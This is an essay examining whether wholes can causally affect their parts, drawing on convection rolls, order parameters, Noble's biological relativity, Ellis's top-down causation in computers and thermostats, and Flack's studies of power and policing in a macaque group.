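In real water, a change in pressure spreads locally at the speed of sound and crosses a five-millimetre layer in about three millionths of a second. The usual equations closely approximate this by treating the fluid as incompressible. In those equations, a change in pressure on one side of the dish affects the other side at once, which makes the influence look global.

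If we surrounded a single fluid element with fluid that had exactly the pressures, temperatures and velocities it meets in a convection roll, but with no roll beyond, the element would move just as it does in the roll for as long as the match lasted. The roll therefore adds nothing to the forces on the element at any moment, but it does explain why the element keeps meeting surroundings that carry it round.

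The argument has another gap, because a fluid element is itself coarse-grained. It contains an enormous number of molecules, which constantly drift between elements. Even if the elements did not determine their own motion, the molecules still might. *Downward Causation in Fluids?* raises a similar worry, noting that Bishop takes the mathematical representation of fluid elements very seriously although its link to the real causes is not well understood.

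In the 2022 book *Emergence in Context*, Bishop and two co-authors call convection rolls a concrete case of ontological emergence, meaning that something new exists in the world and not only in our descriptions. Jennings's *Book Review of Emergence in Context* is sympathetic to contextual emergence but points out that most descriptions of the rolls come closer to weak emergence. Weak emergence seems the right classification, because it fits the evidence from convection without any extra assumption about what the micro level leaves open.

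### Does an order parameter determine anything?

Achim Stephan, the philosopher whose doubts led Hodgson to drop the word "causation", distinguished two readings of Haken's principle. On the descriptive reading, slaving means that a few variables can represent the whole system's behaviour. On the causal reading, the macro entity those variables represent determines what the parts do. Schmietendorf (2026), in *How causal is “circular causality”?*, uses this distinction to ask what synergetics supports. The causal reading needs a further argument, however well experiments confirm the descriptive one. Stephan held that moving from the descriptive reading to the causal one without such an argument commits the fallacy of inferring that one thing caused another because it came first.

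The two-variable example shows why the descriptive reading does not imply the causal one. Algebra allows *s* to be replaced with *q*²/*b* because the two are equal to within a few per cent. The replacement is justified whether or not *q* produces *s*, and whether or not *q* stands for a separate thing in the world.

Synchronisation, another of Schmietendorf's examples, makes the point more directly. Imagine a swarm of fireflies that flash in cycles, each of which speeds up or slows down a little in response to every other firefly. In the simplest model of this kind, which the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced in 1975, the effect of firefly *j* on firefly *i* is proportional to sin(*θ*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ), where *θ* is how far each has got through its cycle. The average of these effects over all *N* fireflies can be written in another way:

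(1/*N*) Σⱼ sin(*θ*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ) = *r* sin(*ψ* − *θ*ᵢ)

On the right, *ψ* is the average position of the swarm in its cycle, and *r* is an order parameter that runs from 0, when the flashes are evenly spread, to 1, when they coincide. The left side contains only terms for pairs of fireflies, while on the right each firefly is drawn towards the swarm's average position, more strongly the better synchronised the swarm is. The two sides are equal for every possible arrangement, so no observation of the fireflies' timing could favour one over the other. Treating *r* as a cause therefore requires a theory of causation that the equations don't provide.

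Schmietendorf compares two such theories. One is Mark Bedau's account of weak emergence, in which the order parameter is a real cause, but its influence is only the combined influence of the parts. The order parameter affects the parts only at later times, which avoids circular causation, and it does not compete with micro causes because it is made up of them. Schmietendorf considers slaving uncontroversial on this reading.

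However, a system can show slaving without being weakly emergent. The two-variable system is an example, since a line of algebra shows where it will settle. Schmietendorf therefore counts a self-organised pattern as weakly emergent only if its full micro explanation cannot be shortened. An order parameter equation does not shorten that explanation in the relevant sense, because it leaves out most of the micro detail. Haken accepted this loss as "the price to be paid in order to find general principles".

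The other theory, Bishop's, holds that macro structures constrain their parts in a sense that Bedau's account does not allow. According to Schmietendorf, this requires constraints to be formal causes, a notion from Aristotle on which the form of a thing helps to explain what its material does. Symmetries, shapes and conservation laws would have to count as causes alongside events. Causes would also have to act at the same moment as their effects, since a roll would influence an element's motion while that motion is part of the roll. Nobody has yet worked out how such formal causes would fit together with ordinary ones. Synergetics also begins from equations that completely specify the micro dynamics, which leaves nothing about those dynamics for the rolls to determine.

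Schmietendorf concludes that synergetics does not establish that order parameters have causal powers of their own, and that current opinion leans towards the reductionist reading. This seems right, because Bedau's reading keeps everything scientists use the slaving principle for, including its predictions and its ability to explain very different systems in the same way.

### Noble's principle of biological relativity

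The physiologist Denis Noble, who published a mathematical model of the heart's rhythm in 1960, locates downward causation in the conditions needed to solve a system's equations. *Biophysics and systems biology* (Noble, 2010) starts from the fact that a set of differential equations has no particular solution until someone specifies its initial and boundary conditions. Initial conditions are the values of all the variables at the start. Boundary conditions describe what happens at the edges of the system, such as the temperatures of the two plates in convection. The equations do not set these conditions, but different conditions can lead to completely different behaviour.

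In *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation*, Noble, Tasaki and colleagues (2019) define upward causation as the process that a model's equations describe, in which lower-level elements interact and change the state of the higher levels. They define downward causation as the higher levels constraining this process "through determining many of the initial and boundary conditions". The principle of biological relativity is that no level is causally privileged a priori (before anyone has done the relevant experiments).

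Noble and Haken apply the idea of downward influence to different things. In a model without spatial dimensions, Noble and colleagues treat the constants as boundary conditions. In the two-variable example, this makes *a* and the starting value of *q* the possible routes for downward causation. The control of *s* by *q*, which Haken called slaving, is part of the equations, so it counts as upward causation under Noble and colleagues' definition.

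Noble and colleagues illustrate their definition with an athlete who trains for hours every day. Training changes which genes are active in the athlete's muscles, heart and lungs, and so changes the conditions under which each muscle fibre works. The equations for a fibre stay much the same, but their solution changes, and the athlete can exercise harder without cramp. Genes alone do not explain the result, since in one pair of identical twins the long-distance runner developed powerful calves and the weightlifter a powerful chest and arms. Athletes' hearts also beat more slowly at rest. Physiologists used to attribute this to the nerves that slow the heart, but more recent work traces it to small RNA molecules that reduce the production of one type of ion channel. The current through these channels, which helps set the heart's pace, can fall by as much as half.

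The heart provides a cleaner test of what a boundary does. The heartbeat starts near the centre of a small patch of tissue called the sinus node and spreads outwards. In the 1990s, researchers simulated the node on a parallel computer, using about 64,000 processors, each representing one cell. The simulated beat started at the edge and spread inwards, because cells near the edge have a faster natural rhythm. The model seemed to be wrong until experimenters cut a real sinus node away from the surrounding atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, and found that its beat also started at the edge. In an intact heart, the electrical properties of the neighbouring atrial cells hold back the edge of the node, so the centre fires first.

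This is good evidence that a boundary can change what the cells inside it do. But the boundary condition consists of atrial cells acting on neighboring node cells, and both are parts of the heart. The experiment therefore shows one part of the heart affecting another, but does not show whether the heart as a whole has any further effect.

### Are boundary conditions causes?

Constraints are clearly causes in one ordinary sense, because changing them changes the outcome. Heating the lower plate starts convection, and cutting the sinus node off from the surrounding tissue moves the origin of the heartbeat. Craver and Bechtel would accept this and object only to calling a whole's effect on its own parts causation. Noble and colleagues reply that setting a boundary condition is coherent, and that equations without such conditions have no definite solution.

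Noble and colleagues are correct that equations require initial and boundary conditions, but this does not show that a higher level has to set them. The initial conditions for a gas, for example, can be the starting positions and velocities of all its molecules, which are micro-level properties.

Which quantities count as boundary conditions also depends on how much of the system the modeller includes. Early models of heart cells treated ion concentrations as fixed. When Dario DiFrancesco and Noble extended such a model in work published in 1985, they had to let the potassium concentration outside the cell vary. They then had to model the pumps that move potassium, followed by the sodium and calcium inside the cell, and then the cell's internal calcium store. The work took five years, and Noble compared it to knocking over a row of dominoes. Each former boundary condition became an interaction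 described by an equation, which on Noble's definitions would move it from downward to upward causation, although nothing in the heart had changed. Noble and colleagues accept that boundaries in models are somewhat arbitrary, which makes it hard to treat the distinction between equations and conditions as one between two kinds of causation in nature.

They also insist that upward and downward causation happen simultaneously, because a computer solving the equations takes every factor into account at each step. But this only shows how to calculate the next state from the present one, and every effect could still come slightly later than its cause. In their best example, training takes months to change an athlete's muscles.

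The principle is easier to defend than the definition. As a rule for research, it means that biologists should not assume, before they have looked, that genes or molecules must be the most important causes. Some levels may still turn out to matter more than others, and Noble has since restricted the principle. In *Biological relativity revisited*, Noble and Ellis give priority to meaning and values when conscious organisms make rational choices. *New lessons from biology for economics and business* (Lee, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), which Noble co-wrote, limits the principle to physical levels, because immaterial causes cannot form the boundary conditions of a physical process. This limit is hard to reconcile with the example of the athlete, whose training began with a decision, unless the decision was itself a physical event.

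### Conditions from outside the system

Many boundary conditions do not come from a higher level, as Noble and colleagues acknowledge. Their models of muscle contain more than a hundred constants, each reflecting an initial or boundary condition. In a real cell, some conditions come from the random jostling of molecules and others from chance events in the environment. Noble and colleagues reserve "downward causation" mainly for influences from the higher level's organisation.

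A thing can influence either another thing or its own parts. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) regard the first case as fairly obvious in biology and set stricter conditions for the second. Plates heating a fluid and weather chilling an animal are both examples of the first case.

A developing animal's skin comes closer to the second case. Bishop describes how feather and hair follicles become evenly spaced, although no gene specifies the position of each one. The lower layer of the skin contracts in places and buckles the upper layer. This squeezes the upper layer's cells, and the pressure switches on the genes that build a follicle. The force comes from inside the animal and acts on a scale much larger than a cell, but it is still exerted by one layer of skin on another.

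The same is true inside a single cell. Noble points out that membranes and internal filaments restrict where proteins can go and what they can react with. A cell inherits this architecture from its parent cell along with its DNA, and DNA contains no template for the fatty molecules that make up much of a membrane. Some of the proteins that the membrane constrains also help to maintain it. Mossio and colleagues call this mutual dependence between constraints a "closure of constraints". It distinguishes a cell from a dish of heated water, where the rolls do nothing to keep the plates at different temperatures and die away once the heating stops. Closure explains how an organism can supply many of its own boundary conditions. It doesn't require the whole to act as an additional cause, because each link in the loop joins one part of the cell to another.

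## How goals, codes and feedback control lower-level processes

A thermostat switches the heating on or off according to how warm the room is, so its effect depends on information about the system's current state, whereas a single-lane road restricts cars in the same way whatever they are doing. In *Top-Down Causation by Information Control*, Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger (2007) argue that living cells similarly use information to control their own molecules. They think information control makes a stronger case for top-down (downward) causation than boundary conditions do, because a reductionist can treat a boundary condition as the complicated effect of simpler processes.

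### A thermostat, step by step

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C. This temperature is the set point, or goal. A sensor measures the air at 19.4 °C, and a comparator subtracts this from the set point to get an error of 0.6 degrees. The thermostat corrects any error of half a degree or more, so it switches the heater on and keeps it on until the sensor reads 20.5 °C. When the room cools to 19.5 °C, the heater comes on again. This is feedback, because each correction changes the temperature that the sensor measures next.

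A simple model shows what the feedback achieves. Let *T* be the indoor temperature and *T*ₒ the outdoor temperature, with time in hours:

d*T*/d*t* = 3*u* − 0.1(*T* − *T*ₒ)

The heater adds three degrees an hour when it is on (*u* = 1) and nothing when it is off (*u* = 0), while the room loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. When it is 5 °C outside, the heater alternates between 40 minutes on and 40 minutes off. At −5 °C, it alternates between two hours on and 24 minutes off. The room stays between 19.5 and 20.5 °C in both cases. Without a thermostat, a heater left at half power would keep the room at 20 °C in the milder weather but let it fall to 10 °C in the colder weather.

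A thermostat's set point determines the room's temperature only within limits that depend on the heater, the walls and the weather. The room ends up in the same narrow range whether it starts at 12 °C or 28 °C. But if the temperature outside fell to −15 °C, the heater would run all the time and the room would get no warmer than 15 °C. In *Top-down causation and emergence*, Ellis concludes that the goal determines the outcome in such a system, and that boundary and initial conditions do not. This is nearly right, but it holds only within those limits.

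The set point leaves much more undetermined about the molecules. At 20 °C, nitrogen molecules move at an average of about 470 metres per second, but roughly one in a hundred is slower than 100 metres per second and one in a hundred is faster than 1,000. The set point does not determine which molecules are fast, where they are, or even which ones are in the room, since someone may have opened a window. No molecule responds to the set point directly. Molecules speed up when they hit the heater's hot surface, then pass on some of that energy by colliding with others.

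A thermostat, like a piston, is separate from the gas it affects. The human body comes closer to the disputed case of a whole affecting its own parts, because the nerves that sense its temperature and the muscles that shiver both belong to it. But each step in the loop is still one part affecting another. *Whole-to-parts causation mechanism* (2026) proposes that the brain as a whole affects its parts through feedback between levels. Any such proposal has to identify what in the brain registers the state of the whole, just as a thermostat needs a sensor.

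### Different operations with the same function

A controller that monitors only the outcome need not specify how it is produced. A thermostat, for example, works equally well with a gas boiler or an electric heater. Auletta and colleagues call a particular pathway of physical and chemical interactions an "operation". Operations that produce the same outcome for a given goal form a functional equivalence class. In cells, for example, some RNA molecules and some proteins can speed up the same kind of reaction despite being very different kinds of molecule. Membership in a class depends on the goal. The boiler and the electric heater are equivalent for warming a room but not for reducing a gas bill.

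An equivalence relation must meet three conditions. Everything must be equivalent to itself. If *a* is equivalent to *b*, then *b* must be equivalent to *a*. If *a* is equivalent to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* must be equivalent to *c*. The last condition matters because most goals allow some tolerance. If two temperatures counted as equivalent whenever they were within half a degree of each other, 19.6 would be equivalent to 20.0, and 20.0 to 20.4, but 19.6 would not be equivalent to 20.4. Because similarity alone can violate the last condition, the goal has to define the class, so that temperatures are equivalent when they all fall within the thermostat's range.

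Auletta and colleagues add that a cell usually has only partial information about what is happening, so it has to use one feature as a sign of something else. A bacterium, for example, may use a temperature gradient as a sign of where to find a source of energy, and many different temperature distributions would guide it there. In a more elaborate example, proteins called activators and repressors turn stretches of DNA on and off, depending on what the organism needs at that stage of its life.

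A goal can control lower-level processes without exerting force on molecules. In Auletta and colleagues' account, only processes at the same level exchange energy or any other conserved quantity, while the goal and the structure of the feedback loop restrict which of those processes happen. They claim that neither the goal nor the loop can be reduced to a lower-level explanation.

### Swapping one enzyme for another

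Auletta and colleagues propose an experimental test for top-down control. Researchers would replace an operation in one organism with a different operation that performs the same function in another. If the first organism still works normally, the two operations are equivalent for it. Both have to work in the same organism, because otherwise the equivalence might exist only in how scientists classify them.

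They apply this test to an experiment by Wegscheid, Condon and Hartmann (2006) on RNase P. This enzyme trims unfinished transfer RNAs, the molecules that bring amino acids to the cell's protein-making machinery. The bacteria *Escherichia coli* and *Bacillus subtilis* have versions with markedly different shapes. In the test tube, only the *B. subtilis* enzyme forms pairs. It also binds unfinished transfer RNA much more tightly than finished transfer RNA, a difference that is smaller for the *E. coli* enzyme. The two enzymes also need different metal ions. Even so, each version could replace the other in living bacteria without loss of function, at least under standard growth conditions.

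Auletta and colleagues see this as a sign that the cell controls the function and that the details of the enzyme do not matter. Wegscheid and colleagues had a simpler explanation, that the two enzymes share the features essential for the job. This explanation is strong because both enzymes descend from a common ancestor and have kept the same catalytic core. Auletta and colleagues admit that they cannot completely rule it out. They suggest a better experiment, replacing a protein with an unrelated RNA molecule that does the same job, perhaps one made in a laboratory, and predict that the cell would still function.

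Even that result would not show information control. A substitute enzyme will work if it makes the same product and the later reactions depend only on that product, whether or not the cell monitors the outcome. To find feedback, researchers would have to disturb the outcome, for example by reducing the supply of finished transfer RNA, and see whether the cell restores the supply. Auletta and colleagues also say that a failure in the proposed test would not necessarily refute top-down causation.

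### Ellis's five kinds

Ellis distinguishes five kinds of top-down causation. The last column of the table sorts them by mechanism.

| Ellis's kind | How it works | Example | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The system's structure, boundary conditions and starting state lead to a single outcome | A computer's wiring and software direct the flow of electrons | Constraint |
| Non-adaptive information control | A feedback loop pursues a fixed goal | A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C | Feedback |
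| Adaptive selection | Variants that suit their surroundings persist and others disappear | Polar bears have genes for white fur, and black bears have genes for black fur | Selection |
| Adaptive information control | A feedback loop's goals change with experience | An animal learns to respond to a sound that signals something else | Feedback and selection |
| Intelligent | People use symbols to compare possible goals and plans | Engineers' plans determine where an aircraft's atoms go | Feedback and selection, with the help of symbols |

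The five kinds therefore combine three mechanisms, and the last two are more complex versions of the second and third. Ellis's later work describes downward causation in Aristotle's terms. *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* (2023) divides it mainly into formal and material causation, and adds final causation, or purpose, for intelligent beings. Treating material causation as downward is hard to reconcile with Auletta and colleagues, who classed material causes as coming from below.

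### From a program to electrons

Ellis's favourite example is the digital computer, because engineers designed every level of it and know how each one works. *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (Ellis and Drossel, 2019) uses the example of a sorting program called Bubblesort. The program goes through a list, compares each number with the next, and swaps them if the first is larger. Given the list 3, 1, 2, it swaps 3 with 1, then 3 with 2, and gets 1, 2, 3. It then goes through the list again, finds nothing to swap, and stops.

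A compiler translates the program into machine code, a sequence of binary instructions for one kind of processor. The processor fetches the instructions one at a time and carries them out using circuits made of transistors. Each transistor has an electrode called a gate, separated from the silicon by a thin layer of oxide. When the voltage on the gate rises above a threshold, it attracts electrons into the silicon beneath, which opens a channel for current to flow. When the voltage falls below the threshold, the channel closes. The result of comparing 3 with 1 is a pattern of such voltages, which determines whether the processor makes the swap.

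If a programmer changes "larger" to "smaller" in the instruction, the list comes out in reverse order and current flows through different transistors at different times. The program therefore makes a difference to what the electrons do, and this is all that Ellis and Drossel mean by causation. Ellis (2012), in *Recognising Top-Down Causation*, describes what happens when someone types on a keyboard as three steps:

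*D*₂ = *B*₁ ∘ *D*₁ ∘ *T*₁

From right to left, the keystroke sets electrons moving (*T*₁), and the electrons pass through the transistors (*D*₁) and produce a pattern of light on the screen (*B*₁). The user notices only the combined effect (*D*₂), that pressing a key makes a letter appear. That effect is real and reliable, but *T*₁ does not require a whole to act on its parts, because a finger presses a key and the key closes a switch.

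The same program can also run on very different hardware. Java programs run on many kinds of processor, and in principle a machine made of relays or hydraulic valves could follow the same logic. Ellis infers that the lower-level physics does not drive the computation. Running the program on different hardware does show that the result does not depend on silicon, and that an explanation confined to silicon would miss what the machines have in common. But each machine still follows the physics of its own components at every step, and the variety of hardware does not show that this physics leaves the machine's output undetermined.

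Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, discusses "multiple realisability", the fact that one function can have many physical forms. Key padlocks and combination padlocks lock in very different ways, but nobody doubts that mechanics explains both. A general law about such things might need a long derivation that covers many alternative mechanisms. Butterfield agrees with Elliott Sober that a derivation "peppered with the word 'or'" can still explain the law.

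### Is the program itself a cause?

Ellis and Drossel also claim that programs are abstract things with causal powers. They argue that a program is not the same as any one copy of it, just as a story is not the same as any one printed book. An anonymous referee objected that every abstract item in a computer has a physical counterpart, which seems to cause all the effects credited to the abstract item. A customer's withdrawal limit at a cash machine, for example, exists in the bank's computer as the physical state of some memory device. Ellis and Drossel reply that if the customer and the bank agreed on a different limit, different electrons would flow.

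This reply is inconclusive because changing the agreement normally changes the record too. If the bank agrees to a limit of £500 but a clerk mistakenly enters £50, the machine stops at £50. The agreement matters because it usually leads someone to make the correct record, which then controls the machine. This suggests that abstract things affect electrons only through their physical copies. Ellis and Drossel could accept that and still argue that we must mention the agreement to explain why the recorded limit is normally £500.

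Ellis and Drossel also argue that a transistor's initial state does not determine what it does, because the voltage on its gate changes over time. This is true of a single transistor, but the voltage usually comes from other transistors in the same computer. They accept that once the program and all its data are in memory, the later outcome is fixed. Their counterexamples depend on new information from outside, such as readings from an aircraft's sensors or a signal from a decaying atom. The need for this information shows that a computer is not a closed system, but not that its logic adds anything to the physics. The program is in memory because someone wrote it and loaded it. Like Campbell's explanation of the termite's jaw, this explains how a structure came to be there.

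Ellis and Drossel's last argument is that physicists cannot derive a transistor's behaviour from the basic equation for its ions and electrons. Physicists instead treat the ions as localised objects, switch to a statistical description of collisions, and add the temperature, the voltage and the impurities in the silicon as separate inputs. This is good evidence that engineers need models at several scales, but weaker evidence that the electrons' motion depends on anything beyond the physics of the device and its surroundings, since a derivation can fail just because the mathematics is too hard. Ellis and Drossel side with the physicist Anthony Leggett, who thinks such derivations are impossible in principle.

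### Patterns that constrain forces

In *How Physical Information Underlies Causation and the Emergence of Systems*, the biologist Keith Farnsworth (2025) tries to explain how information can affect matter by treating it as physical. He defines physical information as a pattern in matter or energy, such as the relative positions of a set of particles. Forces come only from particles at the lowest level, but patterns at any level can constrain how those forces act. For example, the fatty molecules in a cell membrane each have a pattern of electric charge, and together they form a sheet. The sheet can fold into a tube that directs a flow or a bag that keeps some molecules in. These effects depend on how the molecules are arranged, and no single molecule produces them. On this account, a set point is also a physical pattern, and comparing a measurement with it is the simplest form of goal-directedness.

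Farnsworth admits that "downward constraint" would be a more precise name for this than "downward causation". In its usual, stronger sense, downward causation requires the larger pattern to change the internal state of its parts, not just move them. Farnsworth's example is a developing embryo, in which cells release hormones that create differences in concentration across the tissue. The cells then detect the local concentration and turn into different types of cell.

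On this account, only organisation that belongs to the whole counts as a downward source. A gradient that the surroundings impose does not count, even if it is much larger than the cells it affects. The part must belong to the whole, removing it must make some difference to the whole, and it must not belong to any other whole at the same level. Farnsworth applies this strictly and notes that most published examples of embryonic development do not qualify because they start from a pattern the cells did not produce.

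Ellis's criterion is much more permissive. It requires that changing a higher-level condition changes what happens at a lower level, so compressing a gas with a piston counts. The polar bear's genes also count because a different environment would have favoured different genes, even though the bears did not make the snow white. We can use this criterion to find out whether large-scale conditions affect small-scale events, but not whether a whole affects its own parts. Farnsworth's rule is better for the second question.

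However, the rule that a part can belong to only one whole seems too strict. Some immune cells live permanently in the liver, so they belong to both the liver and the immune system, and either could plausibly affect them. More fundamentally, if physical information consists of the positions of particles, then a complete list of those positions already contains the shape of the membrane, so the shape is not a further constraint. Farnsworth is right that no single molecule contains the pattern, but reductionists have always counted the relations among the parts as well as the parts.

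### Butterfield's restatement

Butterfield shows how much of Ellis's classification fits into ordinary two-level dynamics. A rule *T* takes each micro state of a system to the next, and each macro state is a region of the state space. One region, *C**, is the goal. For the thermostat, *C** contains every arrangement of molecules in which the air is between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. Feedback control means that *T* takes every state into *C**, which Butterfield calls "conforming". In this description, the goal is a fact about where *T* leads rather than an extra force, and *T* leads there because of how someone built and set the thermostat.

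Selection uses a different operation, "culling", which removes every individual outside *C**. New individuals in randomly chosen states then replace the ones removed, and the process repeats. If each newcomer has a one-in-ten chance of being in *C**, the proportion outside it falls by a tenth in every round, so a population that starts entirely outside *C** is about 90 per cent inside it after 22 rounds. The environment determines which region is *C**. For adaptive information control, Butterfield lets *C** depend on the past states of the individual and its environment. He treats algorithmic top-down causation as the case in which the micro and macro dynamics agree. He leaves out intelligent top-down causation, but thinks the same framework could describe part of it.

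The restatement shows that feedback and selection need no new forces and no gaps in the micro laws. It does not show that downward causation is an illusion, nor does Butterfield claim this. The model of selection leaves out micro states, so as it stands it cannot represent an influence on them. In the model of adaptive control, individuals change at random until they reach their goals, so the model leaves out the step in which a system measures and reduces its error. Butterfield also accepts that causation involves more than the dependence of one quantity on another, and that Ellis's kinds of downward causation need more than this framework provides.

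Ellis also replies that some higher-level causes are not coarse-grainings. The rules of chess, for example, control how the pieces move, but nobody could obtain them by averaging over the atoms in a chess set. Ellis and Drossel say the same about programs. This is convincing if coarse-graining means averaging. But Ellis (2012) also says that a program is by nature the set of all its possible implementations. Butterfield uses "macro state" to mean a set of physical states that count as one, so on Ellis's definition a program is a coarse-grained description, though a very complicated one.

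### Does nature come in distinct levels?

Ellis's account also assumes that nature is a finite series of distinct levels, each with its own entities and laws and each acting on the levels next to it. Ellis's own tables give reason to doubt this. One lists seventeen levels of matter, from quantum gravity to the observable universe, sorted mainly by size. Ellis and Drossel give a computer two separate hierarchies, one for software and one for hardware, and note that their levels do not match one to one. Engineers can also move a task from software to hardware, and so from one hierarchy to the other, without changing the result. If the number of levels and the boundaries between them depend on what we want to explain, it is unclear what it means for one level to act on the next.

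Ellis would lose little by giving up the idea that nature as a whole divides into levels, since equivalence classes, feedback and selection can all exist without such a division. Equivalence classes need only a fine description, a coarse one, and a mapping between them, which is all that Butterfield uses. Feedback needs a sensor, a comparator and something that can make corrections, and selection needs variants that survive at different rates. Ellis and Drossel's claim that all levels are equally real would be harder to keep, because it assumes a definite set of levels.

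## How components respond to their own estimates of the whole

The parts of a market, a troop of monkeys or a stream of traffic can sense the state of the whole themselves, whereas a thermostat relies on a sensor installed by an engineer. A driver who brakes because the car ahead has braked is responding only to that car. When drivers hear a radio report of a long jam and leave the motorway, they are responding to an estimate of the whole jam, and the jam shrinks if enough of them leave.

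Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, treats cases like the radio report as downward causation. In this account, components estimate a coarse-grained property of their system and "tune" their behaviour to the estimate. When they respond without estimating such a property, Flack calls it only feedback. Critics of downward causation object that a pattern is not a material thing and so cannot cause anything. Flack replies that the components perceive the pattern and produce the effects themselves.

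This account leaves out several examples that other authors include, such as a fluid element in a convection roll and a firefly in Kuramoto's model, because neither has any estimate of the whole.

### From environment to aggregate and back

Flack is interested in systems that summarise their own behaviour, a process she calls endogenous coarse-graining. A physicist who describes a gas by its temperature also coarse-grains it, but from outside, and the molecules do not use the result.

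Share prices, one of Flack's examples, illustrate the scheme. The environment, *E*, includes how well a company is really doing. Each trader learns a little about this, and a process, *P*, turns what they learn into behaviour, *M*, which here is orders to buy and sell. The exchange matches the orders, and this collective computation, *C*, produces the aggregate, *S*, which is the price. Traders then draw conclusions from the price and change their orders. Flack labels this step *D*, and it covers both how a component estimates *S* and what it does with the estimate. The downward influence occurs in this step.

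A stock's price depends partly on the company and partly on how traders react to one another. Flack suggests using information theory to separate these contributions. If the environment contributes little, she concludes, the components are largely constructing the macroscopic world they respond to.

An exchange publishes its prices, but most components have to estimate the aggregate from their own limited experience. Flack therefore requires the aggregate to change more slowly than both the behaviour that produces it and the process of estimating it. Suppose a monkey wins 70 per cent of its fights in the long run. Its record will typically be off by about ten percentage points after 20 fights and about three after 200. If its true chance of winning changed every week and 200 fights took a year, the record would mix dozens of different values and would not describe any of them. If the aggregate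 changed as fast as the fights, it would predict the next fight no better than the result of the previous fight does.

An animal may also need less memory if it tracks a slowly changing aggregate, because it can remember the summary and forget the individual fights. Flack offers this as a possibility, since nobody yet knows what the animals store.

### Apparent and effective downward causation

Flack calls the weak form "apparent" downward causation. It requires an aggregate that changes more slowly than the components' behaviour, and at least one component that adjusts its behaviour according to an estimate of that aggregate. The estimate can be wrong, and it can differ between components.

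The strong form, "effective" downward causation, has five conditions:

- The aggregate predicts the future state of the system.
- Small disturbances do not change it much.
- Nearly all the components use estimates of it when they decide what to do.
- Their estimates largely agree.
- As the estimates converge, the mutual information between the components' behaviour and the aggregate increases, so that knowing one tells us more about the other.

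Components can respond differently to the same estimate. Two traders can agree on what a share costs while one buys and the other sells. Flack thinks too much uniformity would make the system fragile, because a small disturbance could then move all the components at once.

"Weak" and "strong" here refer to how many components tune their behaviour and how well they do it. The terms are unrelated to weak and strong emergence, and a system could meet all five conditions even if its behaviour followed entirely from its micro rules. The conditions are matters of degree, and Flack sets no threshold for "nearly all" or "largely", so two researchers with the same data could disagree about whether a system qualifies. She also leaves open whether her concept satisfies strict definitions of causation.

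In 2017 Flack compared this process with deep neural networks, citing experiments by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby in which networks first fitted their training data and then compressed it. Andrew Saxe and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks can generalise well without a compression phase, so compression is not a general explanation of how networks learn.

### Fights, signals and power in a group of macaques

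Flack's main case is a captive group of pigtailed macaques, a Southeast Asian monkey, at the Yerkes primate centre in Georgia. *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems* (Flack, 2012) reviews the studies of this group. It had 84 members, 48 of them socially mature. Flack watched them for 156 hours over 20 weeks in 1998 and recorded every fight and signal she could see.

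The outcome of a fight between two monkeys depends on lasting differences, such as size, experience and allies, but also on passing ones, such as tiredness or who is nearby. During the study, 761 pairs fought, and the result changed between a pair's consecutive fights 292 times. A monkey that judged an opponent by their latest fight would therefore sometimes misjudge it.

After losing often enough, a monkey begins to bare its teeth silently at the likely winner, even when the two are only passing each other. Flack interprets this peaceful signal to mean that the monkey accepts a subordinate role and will give way in future conflicts. Pairs that use the signal peacefully groom and reconcile more, and fight less, than pairs that use it only during fights. Some fighting continues, which allows the relationship to reverse if the weaker monkey becomes the stronger.

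Only two of the 704 pairs that exchanged these signals reversed their direction. Flack calculates that the signals changed about 165 times more slowly than fight outcomes, although the totals she reports give a ratio closer to 135. Either figure may be too high for macaques in general, because she collected the data during a period she classed as stable, meaning that no signal reversal changed any monkey's power score.

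Together, the signals form a network that shows how the group regards each member. Flack defines a monkey's power as how much the group agrees that it can win fights. A simple score multiplies the number of signals a monkey receives by the number of monkeys that send them. A monkey that receives 100 signals from one other monkey scores 100, while one that receives ten signals from each of ten others scores 1,000. Most of the macaques had low scores and a few had very high ones.

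Power then affects behaviour. A monkey that breaks up a fight between two others risks being attacked by both, but the most powerful monkeys face almost no risk because nobody challenges them. In *A Family of Algorithms for Computing Consensus about Node State*, Brush, Krakauer and Flack (2013) compared the scores with records of about a thousand fights, including how often fighters asked a monkey for support, how aggressively it intervened and how much aggression it met when it did. The simple score accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in these three measures taken together, compared with 45 per cent for the number of signallers alone.

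The fit is impressive, but it was much closer among the most powerful quarter of the monkeys than among the least powerful. A few exceptional animals can produce a high correlation, so it is weak evidence that nearly all the monkeys adjust their behaviour to power, as the strong form requires. Fighting ability could also explain much of the correlation, because a monkey that wins most of its fights will receive more signals and suffer fewer attacks whether or not any monkey estimates the consensus.

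Flack expects power to change more slowly than any single relationship, since many signals have to change before a monkey's power score does, but she acknowledges that there was not enough data to measure this. She adds that power must not change too slowly, because fighting ability changes over the years and an outdated ranking would mislead the monkeys that relied on it.

### Removing the monkeys that police fights

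In *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005) also tested what happens when the most powerful males stop breaking up fights. They shut the three highest-ranking males indoors for ten hours on a randomly chosen day every two weeks. The males could still see and hear the group but had little physical contact with it. The researchers waited two hours for the disturbance to pass, then watched the rest of the group for eight. This gave them 78 hours of observation without the males to compare with 156 hours under normal conditions.

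The three males and the top-ranking female did most of the policing. They averaged about 35 effective interventions each, compared with about six for the other mature monkeys. The researchers left the top female in place because removing her might have unsettled the ranking of the other females.

Across the 32 measures they compared, aggression generally rose and friendly behaviour generally fell. Aggression became more intense, especially when monkeys joined in other monkeys' fights. The average share of conflicts that ended in friendly contact fell from 25 to 17 per cent, and the monkeys groomed and played less. No other monkey took over the policing. The rate of conflict hardly changed, at about 7.1 an hour with the males present and 7.3 without them, though the first figure may include fights that involved the males. The clearest effect was therefore on how conflicts spread and how well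 the monkeys made up afterwards.

The group's social networks changed too. Removing three males automatically leaves the other monkeys with three fewer possible partners, so Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, deleted those males from the records of normal days before comparing them. The remaining monkeys still had fewer grooming and play partners on days when the males were indoors. They also tended to sit near their companions' companions, so the group became more cliquish.

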